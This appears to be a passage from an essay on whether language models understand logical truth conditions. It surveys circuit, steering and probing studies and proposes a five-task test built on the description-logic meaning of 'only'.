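Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, used patching to find out how GPT-2 Medium completes the argument about A, B and C. They looked mainly at attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. They found a circuit, a small group of heads that work together in four stages:

- Early heads favour B, the wrong answer, because "A are" was followed by B the last time it occurred.
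- Other heads collect the information that B occurs twice.
- A head in layer 11 uses this information to suppress B.
- Later heads carry information about C to the end of the text, and C overtakes B.

To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of selected heads with its average, which removes whatever is specific to the argument. The preference for C fell when they did this to the heads in the circuit, so the circuit was necessary, and stayed intact when they did it to all the other heads, so the circuit was also sufficient. This also held when the arguments used numbers instead of letters, and when they used "each A is B" instead of "all A are B".

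The circuit remained necessary when the arguments used ordinary words. It was largely sufficient for arguments with true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal", but not for those with false ones, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond". Kim and colleagues suggest that heads carrying beliefs about the world interfere with the circuit. The result for false premises doesn't fit that explanation very well, because silencing the other heads should have helped if they only interfered.

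Another of their experiments is better evidence. The choice between "blond" and "people" should not depend on whether the argument is about pilots, so the researchers replaced the first term with another. This made no difference on average when the terms were letters, but when they were words, the preference for the right answer fell by 0.66 on the network's internal scale. The effect varied widely between arguments. Something about the particular words was affecting a choice that should not logically depend on them.

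The circuit is also used in some other forms of syllogism. Of the 15 forms that are valid even with empty classes, GPT-2 Medium completed four correctly at least 60% of the time, and the circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four. None of the four contains "no" or "not". On the form that matches the negative-inclusion rule from the DL-Lite study (all C1 are C2, no C3 is C2, so no C1 is C3), the model preferred the correct term only 8% of the time.

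Kim and colleagues found similar patterns in the other sizes of GPT-2, in Llama 3.2 1B, and in the two larger of four Pythia networks, but the patterns in the two smaller Pythia networks were erratic. Two Qwen 2.5 networks suppressed the repeated term at a different position. Pythia-1B showed the compatible pattern but correctly completed only 30% of the arguments that used letters, so having the mechanism didn't guarantee success. All these networks are very small by current standards, and the pattern was more complicated in larger versions of GPT-2.

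The circuit works with arbitrary letters, which counts against the idea that these systems only repeat familiar sentences. But suppressing a repeated term is very different from working out what is true in every interpretation. Given "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", a system that only suppressed the repeated term would write C. That conclusion doesn't follow, because A could contain one object, C another, and B both. All 15 forms in the study are valid, so the results don't show whether GPT-2 makes this mistake. Kim and colleagues describe the circuit as a form of error correction, unlike an expert's systematic use of abstract rules.

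### Steering the verdict

Another kind of intervention, activation steering, adds the same list of numbers to an activation each time the language model runs. Valentino, Kim and colleagues used it to reduce content effects in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025). They probed eight small language models for validity and plausibility, and found that information about both peaked in the third quarter of the layers. They then took the average activation when a model judged syllogisms correctly, subtracted the average when it judged them incorrectly, and added a multiple of the difference at the last word of each new argument. A negative multiple pushes the activation in the opposite direction.

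These are the results for four of the language models, at the strength that worked best for each:

| Language model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Content effect before | Content effect after | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.17 | 73.56 | 44.04 | 6.35 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.27 | 85.10 | 30.77 | 14.04 | +0.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.00 | 83.27 | 8.46 | 1.92 | +0.6 |
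| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.85 | 89.90 | 5.39 | 0.96 | −1.5 |

Qwen's remaining effect is effectively zero. By the formula that Kartáč and colleagues derived, an unbiased system with 90% accuracy would still be expected to show an effect of about 1.4 on a test of 2,400 arguments, the number Valentino and colleagues report for their test.

The last column shows that the best results for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B came from pushing activations towards the average behind *wrong* verdicts, which would be strange if the difference between the averages represented good reasoning. Valentino and colleagues found that negative strengths generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and positive ones on invalid arguments, so steering seems largely to shift the systems towards answering "valid" or "invalid", rather than make them ignore content. Their measure of the content effect, like SemEval's, also includes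 any tendency to favour one answer, so correcting that tendency lowers the measure even if believable conclusions have as much influence as before.

Adding the same numbers every time did not help Llama 3.2 3B. Valentino and colleagues then made the direction depend on the argument. Their program compared each new activation with stored ones from labelled arguments, took a majority vote among the most similar ones, and pushed the verdict towards "valid" or "invalid" accordingly. Accuracy rose from 77.79% to 92.60%, and the content effect fell from 17.50 to 4.04.

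The activations were a better guide to validity than the language model's own answers, so the model was not making full use of the information they contained. That information needn't be about truth conditions. The arguments came from a limited set of forms, and the most similar stored activations may have belonged to arguments of the same form. In that case, the program was using something like a table of forms.

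Steering carried over only partly to ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises. Llama 3.2 1B rose from 49.6% to 53.6% and Qwen 2.5 7B from 53.6% to 56.4%, but Gemma 2 9B fell from 62.2% to 52.2%. Gemma also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) gives more direct evidence of how beliefs influence verdicts. It describes two very similar directions in the activations, one that shifts judgements of validity and another that shifts judgements of plausibility. The more similar the two directions are, the larger the content effect tends to be. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, pushing activations along the plausibility direction changed verdicts on validity, and pushing them along the validity direction changed verdicts on plausibility. These language models seem to represent validity and plausibility in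 overlapping ways, whereas the formal semantics keeps them separate.

### What a grasp of interpretations would look like from inside

A system can represent whether an inference is valid regardless of how it reached that judgment, including by matching patterns. A representation of a concept's extension, the set of things the concept applies to, would be better evidence that a language model grasps truth conditions if it changed correctly as facts were added and the model used it to answer.

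Suppose a language model reads the interpretation I, in which a has the child b and b has the child c, together with the line that defines a parent as anything with a child. The things whose children are all parents are a and c. Researchers could look for the activations that represent b as having a child and change them to what they would be if b had none. If the model works from the extensions, its answer should change from {a, c} to {b, c}. The object a drops out because its only child is no longer a parent, and b is added because it no longer has any children. A model relying on an association between "parent" and "child" would be unlikely to remove a and add b.

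An ontology makes the search harder because it can leave facts open, such as whether Mary is a parent. A system would need to mark her status as open or to consider several situations in turn.

The closest experiments used small worlds described in text. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Belinda Li and colleagues studied stories that begin by stating what each of several beakers contains. They trained a probe to read a beaker's final contents from the activations at the words that gave its initial contents. A static word embedding could not supply this, because it would stay the same whatever happened later in the story. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* also describes work by Feng and colleagues in 2024, whose probes recover lists of facts such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). A complete list of the LivesIn facts would be the extension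 of that role in the small world.

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) used a grid navigation task where they knew exactly which hidden variables had produced the training text. This let them draw firmer conclusions from their probes, and they report robust evidence that language models can learn the concepts underlying a text.

These results make it plausible that a language model could represent an interpretation, but none of the experiments used an ontology. They also did not test whether a model represents the extension of a concept like Parent, which has to be worked out from a definition, or whether it marks which facts the text leaves open.

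### How much researchers can see

Finding such a representation in a current language model would be much harder than finding a circuit in GPT-2. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

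In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire offers the more optimistic working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in networks with trillions of parameters. If so, they could study a network's parts directly instead of first training a second network to untangle them. They would still have to work out how those parts combine to produce a verdict on an ontology.

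The question about extensions concerns one kind of representation, so answering it may not require a complete account. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't require researchers to choose a property in advance. They could apply it to a language model reading about John and Mary and check whether the descriptions mention who is a parent. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so if a description mentioned Mary's children, researchers would still need an intervention to show that the model's answer depended on that information.

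Some of the evidence may also appear in what the language model writes. If it writes out a countermodel before answering, anyone can check the extensions. Lindsey warns, however, that as language models become more capable, they may do more of their thinking without writing it down, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. A language model that gives a correct verdict without writing out a countermodel may therefore still have considered one.

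## What a test would need to tell understanding from pattern matching

A few good answers are usually enough to show that a student knows what a haiku is. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is because people misunderstand concepts in few and regular ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions expose the mistake. The same questions are a fair test of a language model only if its misunderstandings resemble people's.

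Their formal version starts with the set X of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. A reading of the concept marks each string in X as valid or invalid. (Mancoridis and colleagues call this an "interpretation", but it is different from the interpretations of description logic.) The correct reading is f*. The readings that people can have make up the set Fₕ, and those that language models can have make up Fₗ. Two definitions follow:

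- A keystone set is a minimal set of strings such that any reading in Fₕ that agrees with f* on all of them is f*.
- A language model has potemkin understanding if its reading agrees with f* on a keystone set but differs from f* somewhere else. Each string where it differs is a potemkin, a name taken from the sham villages of Russian legend.

A keystone set is therefore a valid test of language models if Fₗ = Fₕ. It would also be valid if every reading a language model can have were one people can have too.

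Take the concept ∀hasChild.Doctor, "has only doctor children". People fall into four kinds: those with no children, those whose children are all doctors, those who have children but none who are doctors, and those with some of each. The correct reading includes the first two kinds. Suppose there are only two possible misreadings. One leaves out the childless, and the other confuses "only" with "some" and so includes the second and fourth kinds. Asking whether a person without children counts exposes both mistakes, because only the correct reading includes such a person. This question is therefore a keystone set on its own.

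But there are 2⁴, or 16, ways to include or exclude the four kinds, and eight of them include the childless. If a language model could have any of the 16 readings, the right answer to the keystone question would still leave seven wrong readings possible, including one in which everybody counts as having only doctor children.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had correctly defined. The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for generating examples that met constraints, and 0.40 for editing examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a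 word that didn't rhyme, and then agreed that it didn't rhyme.

The first figure is double the language models' error rate, which was about 27.5%. The researchers doubled it so that tossing a coin, which gets half the classifications wrong, would score 1. The other two figures are ordinary error rates.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, mistakenly halves all three figures. GPT-4o's failure rate for generating examples in game theory was 0.78, or seven of the nine concepts. The researchers can't have doubled that figure, because GPT-4o would then have failed on three and a half concepts.

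The post's other objections are stronger. Students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and the study has no human scores for comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors they think nobody who understood the concept would make. But examples can't show how much larger the gap between defining a concept and using it is in language models than in people.

The post also mocks the source of the psychology examples, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Psychologists labelled the examples by majority vote, but whether a stranger's post shows "naive cynicism" is still less clear-cut than whether a strategy is dominant. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 41% of the psychology examples and 9% of the game theory examples. Generating game theory examples, however, took more than a grasp of the concept. Even a person who understood it perfectly could get one task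 wrong, because it required a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and a set number of outcomes in which nobody could gain without someone else losing.

One of the study's measures requires no experts or human scores. The researchers had each language model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then separately asked it which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, while o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, did so less than 2% of the time. All of these systems date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the argument about exams doesn't depend on the figures. *Position* (2025) makes a similar argument about intelligence and personality tests, which psychologists validate on a particular human population and which may not measure the same thing outside it.

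### One small interpretation and five tasks

A test for ontologies should therefore not assume that a language model which gets one kind of question right will get the others right too. It should ask about the same piece of logic in several ways, chosen so that different methods of answering lead to different results. "Only" is a good subject because its logical meaning differs from what people usually take it to mean. Here is an interpretation L in which just one object has a child:

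- Δᴸ = {1, 2, 3}
- hasChildᴸ = {(1, 2)}
- Doctorᴸ = {2}

The extension of ∃hasChild.Doctor, "has some doctor child", is {1}. The extension of ∀hasChild.Doctor, "has only doctor children", is {1, 2, 3}, because objects 2 and 3 have no children and so satisfy it trivially, as c did in the interpretation I. "Only" therefore doesn't entail "some". An even smaller countermodel has a single childless object, which is in the second extension but not the first.

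Now take two short ontologies about Ann and Bob:

- Version A: Ann has only doctor children. Ann has a child.
- Version B: Ann has only doctor children. Bob has a child.

In version A, it follows that Ann has a doctor child, since she has a child and all her children are doctors. This doesn't follow in version B, because she may have no children. L is a countermodel if Bob is object 1 and Ann is object 3.

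The table gives five tasks based on this example. A system that understands the truth conditions should give the right answers. The third column shows the answers expected from a system that relies on how people normally use the words. For example, people rarely say "she has only doctor children" about someone with no children. The last column shows the answers expected from a system that has memorised which forms of argument are valid, such as those in the table of 24 syllogisms, and rejects all others.

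| Task | Right answer | Relying on everyday usage | Relying on memorised forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge versions A and B | Yes, no | Yes, yes | Yes, no |
| 2. Judge them again with a1, b1, R7 and C4 in place of Ann, Bob, hasChild and Doctor | Yes, no | May differ from task 1 | Yes, no |
| 3. Find the extension of ∀hasChild.Doctor in L | {1, 2, 3} | {1} | No method |
| 4. Give a countermodel for version B | L, among others | None, since the conclusion seems to follow | No method |
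| 5. Judge A and B with "only" defined as "at least one, and no others" | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | Yes, no |

### Questions in matched pairs

The DL-Lite study's measure was flawed because a program that always answers "yes" scores 100% on a list of entailments. Pairing each entailment with a near-identical statement that does not follow lowers that program's score to 50%. Counting a pair only when both answers are right lowers it to zero, while random guessing scores 25% on average.

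*Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026) scored language models in this way on modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. In modal logic, a statement is necessary at a world if it is true at every world accessible from there, and possible if it is true at some accessible world. "Necessary" works like "only", and "possible" like "some". A world with no access to any world, even itself, is like a person without children, so everything is necessary there and nothing is possible. "If p is necessary, then p is possible" is therefore valid if every world must have access to some world, but not in general. Each pair in the study contains the same question under two different rules, such as with and without this requirement, that lead to opposite answers.

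In Andrieu and Sileo's larger set of 800 pairs, one rule in each pair was stricter than the other, and the stricter rule always went with "yes". A program that read the rule and ignored the question could therefore get 63.5% of the pairs right. GPT-5.6 Terra got 62.9%. The researchers then made another 160 pairs in which each rule goes with "yes" as often as with "no", so that such a program can't get more than 50%. Four of the five language models they tested, all answering without reasoning first, scored between 2.5% and 25.0% on these. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 65.0%, and would have scored higher if all its replies had been usable.

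Versions A and B need the same precaution, since a system could learn to answer "no" whenever Bob appears. If we add that Bob has only doctor children too, and ask whether he has a doctor child, the answers reverse.

In *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026), ten language models read a few premises and picked which of six conclusions follow. The wrong conclusions used the same names and predicates as the right ones. In 58.4% of the 980 wrong answers, the model picked the right conclusion but also at least one that doesn't follow. A test with only conclusions that follow would have missed these errors.

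The same study compared ordinary words with nonsense words in the style of Lewis Carroll, as in "All raths are uffish". Average accuracy was 83.0% in English and 84.4% in nonsense, so the words seem to have made little difference. But the English sentences were about things like donkeys chasing monkeys, which nobody has strong beliefs about. The averages could also be similar even if models got different questions right in each version, so task 2 should count how often a model answers both the original and the renamed question correctly.

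Renaming can also help explain an error. Suppose a language model wrongly accepts version B when it is about Ann's children, but rejects it when it is about a1 and R7. Something it associates with families has probably misled it. If it makes the mistake in both cases, the word "only" is a more likely cause.

### Extensions and countermodels

A system that always lists every object would pass Task 3, because the right answer is the whole domain. We can fix this by adding object 4, whose only child is 3, and object 5, whose children are 2 and 3. Neither has only doctor children, so the right answer is still {1, 2, 3}. The enlarged interpretation includes all four kinds of people, so this one question distinguishes all 16 readings of "has only doctor children".

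A similar question would detect a system that confuses truth with entailment, as in Carnap's problem. If Ann is object 3, "Ann has no doctor child" is true in L, but version B does not entail it.

Countermodels are harder, because the language model has to find a suitable interpretation and not just evaluate one. Rabern and colleagues gave their ten models 300 invalid arguments in logical notation and asked for a countermodel with the domain {0, 1, 2}. They had checked that each argument has a countermodel of this size. The arguments came from the two-variable fragment of first-order logic, which can express every statement of the description logic ALC. The solver Z3 accepted any answer that made all the premises true and the conclusion false. The table compares six of the models on this task and on choosing which conclusions follow:

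| Language model | Choosing what follows (%) | Building countermodels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95 | 42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96 | 89 |
| o3 | 99 | 99 |

The first four could usually tell what follows, but when something didn't follow, they usually failed to produce a countermodel. We would expect this from a system that is competent at inference but doesn't have much grasp of truth conditions.

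The two tasks also differ in notation, with premises in words for the first and in symbols for the second, and choosing from a list is easier than specifying a whole interpretation. The notation is unlikely to explain most of the gap, since GPT-4o translated 73% of sentences into correct formulas. Neither task's prompt limited how much reasoning the model could write.

Of the 2,020 failed countermodels, 72.9% were properly formed but did not work as countermodels, typically because a premise was false in them. The language model may have misjudged the premise or stopped searching too soon. Task 3 can separate these explanations because it supplies the interpretations. If a language model evaluates the premises correctly in them, its problem is with searching rather than with truth conditions.

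Qwen3-32B and o3 are trained to reason before they answer. Both date from the spring of 2025, so language models have been able to build countermodels of this size since then. o3 had to find a suitable assignment for every symbol in each of 300 different arguments, which is strong evidence against the view that language models can only match forms of argument.

But some countermodels are easy to guess. With three objects, one concept and one role, there are 4,096 interpretations, and the statement "whatever has only doctor children has a doctor child" is false in 1,352 of them (33%). One of these has no doctors and no children, so a system that always made everything empty would pass. Version B is a better question because somebody in it must have a child. It has 36,864 interpretations, counting the ways to assign Ann and Bob to objects, and 2,688 of them (7%) are countermodels.

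A model can also learn to build countermodels without getting better at judging arguments. Rabern and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 100,000 examples of countermodels. Its score on building them rose from 0% to 23.0%, but its score on choosing what follows from the premises fell from 36.7% to 32.0%. When they also trained it to translate into logic, the second score fell to 21.3%, mainly because the model often stopped giving a definite answer. The definite answers it did give were about as accurate as before.

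### When "only" means something else

A language model could have learned the textbook meaning of "only" as a pattern, including that it holds for people with no children. Task 5 tests for this by redefining "only" as "at least one, and no others". Under this definition, the extension of ∀hasChild.Doctor in L shrinks to {1}, and version B now entails that Ann has a doctor child. A system that ignores the definition and relies on everyday usage will give the same answer, so a correct answer to task 5 is weak evidence of understanding unless the system also gets task 1 right.

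It also helps to add a definition that matches neither everyday usage nor the textbooks. For example, "only" could mean "no", so that "Ann has only doctor children" says that none of her children is a doctor. The extension in L is then {2, 3} and the conclusion follows in neither version, a set of answers that no familiar pattern produces.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used the same strategy on 11 tasks. Language models had to add in base 9 instead of base 10, run programs in a version of Python that counts list items from 1, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. A model with a general method should do about as well under the new rules as under the usual ones, while one that has learned a procedure for the usual case should do worse. GPT-4 and three other systems of the time did consistently worse, and some fell from near-perfect to near-zero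 accuracy in two-digit addition. They still did better than chance on most tasks, so Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

Their logic task rewrote premises to contradict common sense but kept the usual meanings of connectives such as "and", "or" and "not", so it was closer to a test of content effects. Their method suggests an improvement to task 5. Before counting an error against a model, they checked that it had understood the new rule. For example, they asked which number comes next in base 9. In task 5, one could ask whether a person without children has only doctor children under the new definition. If a model answers correctly but then misjudges version B, it has understood the definition but failed to apply it.

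The changed task can also be harder in itself. Addition in base 11 requires an extra digit, and Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse with unfamiliar rules if they had little time. Redefining "only" as "at least one, and no others" adds a condition to check. Redefining it as "no" doesn't make the logic more complicated, so an error under that definition is easier to attribute to the old meaning.

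*When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment on logical connectives. Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro answered 30 trick questions about logic and circuits. On those that redefined an operator or a gate, they scored 85.7%, 85.7% and 71.4%, or six, six and five out of seven. One question defined AB, which normally means "A and B", as "A or B", and asked for a simpler form of "AB or (not A)B". Under this definition the expression is always true, but ChatGPT and Gemini answered B, which is correct for the normal meaning. Seven questions are too few to rank the systems, but task 5 is meant to detect this kind of error.

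Another error is more debatable. The question described a NAND gate that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is how an AND gate works. Claude rejected the description and used the standard definition of NAND. Thota and colleagues count this as a failure to follow the definition, but an engineer given this description would probably suspect a mistake too. Test writers should state that the unusual meaning is deliberate.

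Redefining ordinary nouns can change a language model's output considerably. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), telling a model that "letter" means "mouse" raised the probability of "letter" at the end of "The cat chased the tiny gray" from 0% to 59%. This just requires substituting one word for another, but a new meaning for "only" changes which inferences are valid, and the model has to work out those changes.

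### Written working and outside programs

A language model's accuracy can depend heavily on whether it may reason in writing before it answers. On Andrieu and Sileo's 160 balanced pairs, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 4.4% when it answered at once and 88.1% when it reasoned first, with the same prompts. In one example, its reasoning included the same point as the one about people without children: a premise about all accessible worlds is "vacuously true" if there are none. This led it to correct its answer.

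Reasoning can also change how a model reads the question. In everyday English, "some of her children are doctors" suggests that not all of them are, but in logic it doesn't. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that 30 of 40 open reasoning models read "some" or "or" more literally when they thought before answering. GPT-5 used the everyday reading of "some" 20.6 percentage points less often at its highest level of effort than at its lowest. So a model that accepts version B without thinking first may be reading "only" in its conversational sense and still be able to apply the logical one.

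A language model's written working should therefore count as its own work. We let students use scratch paper, and we don't think a logician who draws a diagram understands less than one who doesn't. A test that bans written working measures how much a model can do in a single step, not how well it understands, and the result should be reported that way.

A plausible derivation doesn't prove that the language model reasoned correctly. Andrieu and Sileo quote a derivation by GPT-4.1 that relies on every world having access to itself, but the step it takes requires access to be transitive. Countermodels are easier to mark than explanations because a program can check whether they make every premise true and the conclusion false.

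If a language model translates version B into OWL and passes it to an outside reasoner such as HermiT, the reasoner produces the verdict. The model deserves credit for the translation, which takes some grasp of what "only" means and can go wrong. In the study by Rabern and colleagues, about half of the 1,803 wrong translations into logic were well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning. A reasoner would have accepted each of them and given a correct answer to the wrong question. The combination may still be the best choice for someone who just wants a reliable answer. But a test of the language model should score it separately, especially on tasks 3 and 4, where a program can do everything after the translation.

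### What a pass would show

Suppose we make 100 versions of the example, with different roles and concepts in place of children and doctors, and a language model gets 90% right on each of the five tasks. If its successes on the five tasks were independent, it would get all five right in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the versions. If a single ability were behind all five, the errors would tend to fall on the same versions, and that share would be closer to 90%. The share of versions with all five answers right is therefore more informative than the five separate scores. A high share isn't conclusive, since errors may also fall on the same versions because those versions are harder for any method.

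Tasks 1, 2 and 5 measure inferential competence. A model that passes them should do well on similar questions, but not necessarily on an ontology with thousands of statements or on arguments with "only" nested inside "only". Mancoridis and colleagues make the same point about exams, where a good score guarantees success only on questions of the same kind. To be sure of more, we would need a list of the misreadings a language model can have, and nobody has one.

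Tasks 3 and 4 measure grasp of truth conditions directly. A language model that succeeds on new, randomly generated cases has this ability for interpretations of the same size. It doesn't matter how the model succeeds, so a short program that tried all 36,864 interpretations for version B would have the ability too. Searle would therefore not accept a pass as proof of understanding. A pass also wouldn't prove that the model uses this ability when it only judges whether something follows. Proving that may take evidence from inside the network.

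None of the five tasks measures grasp of reference, and task 2 even requires the answers to stay the same when Doctor becomes C4.
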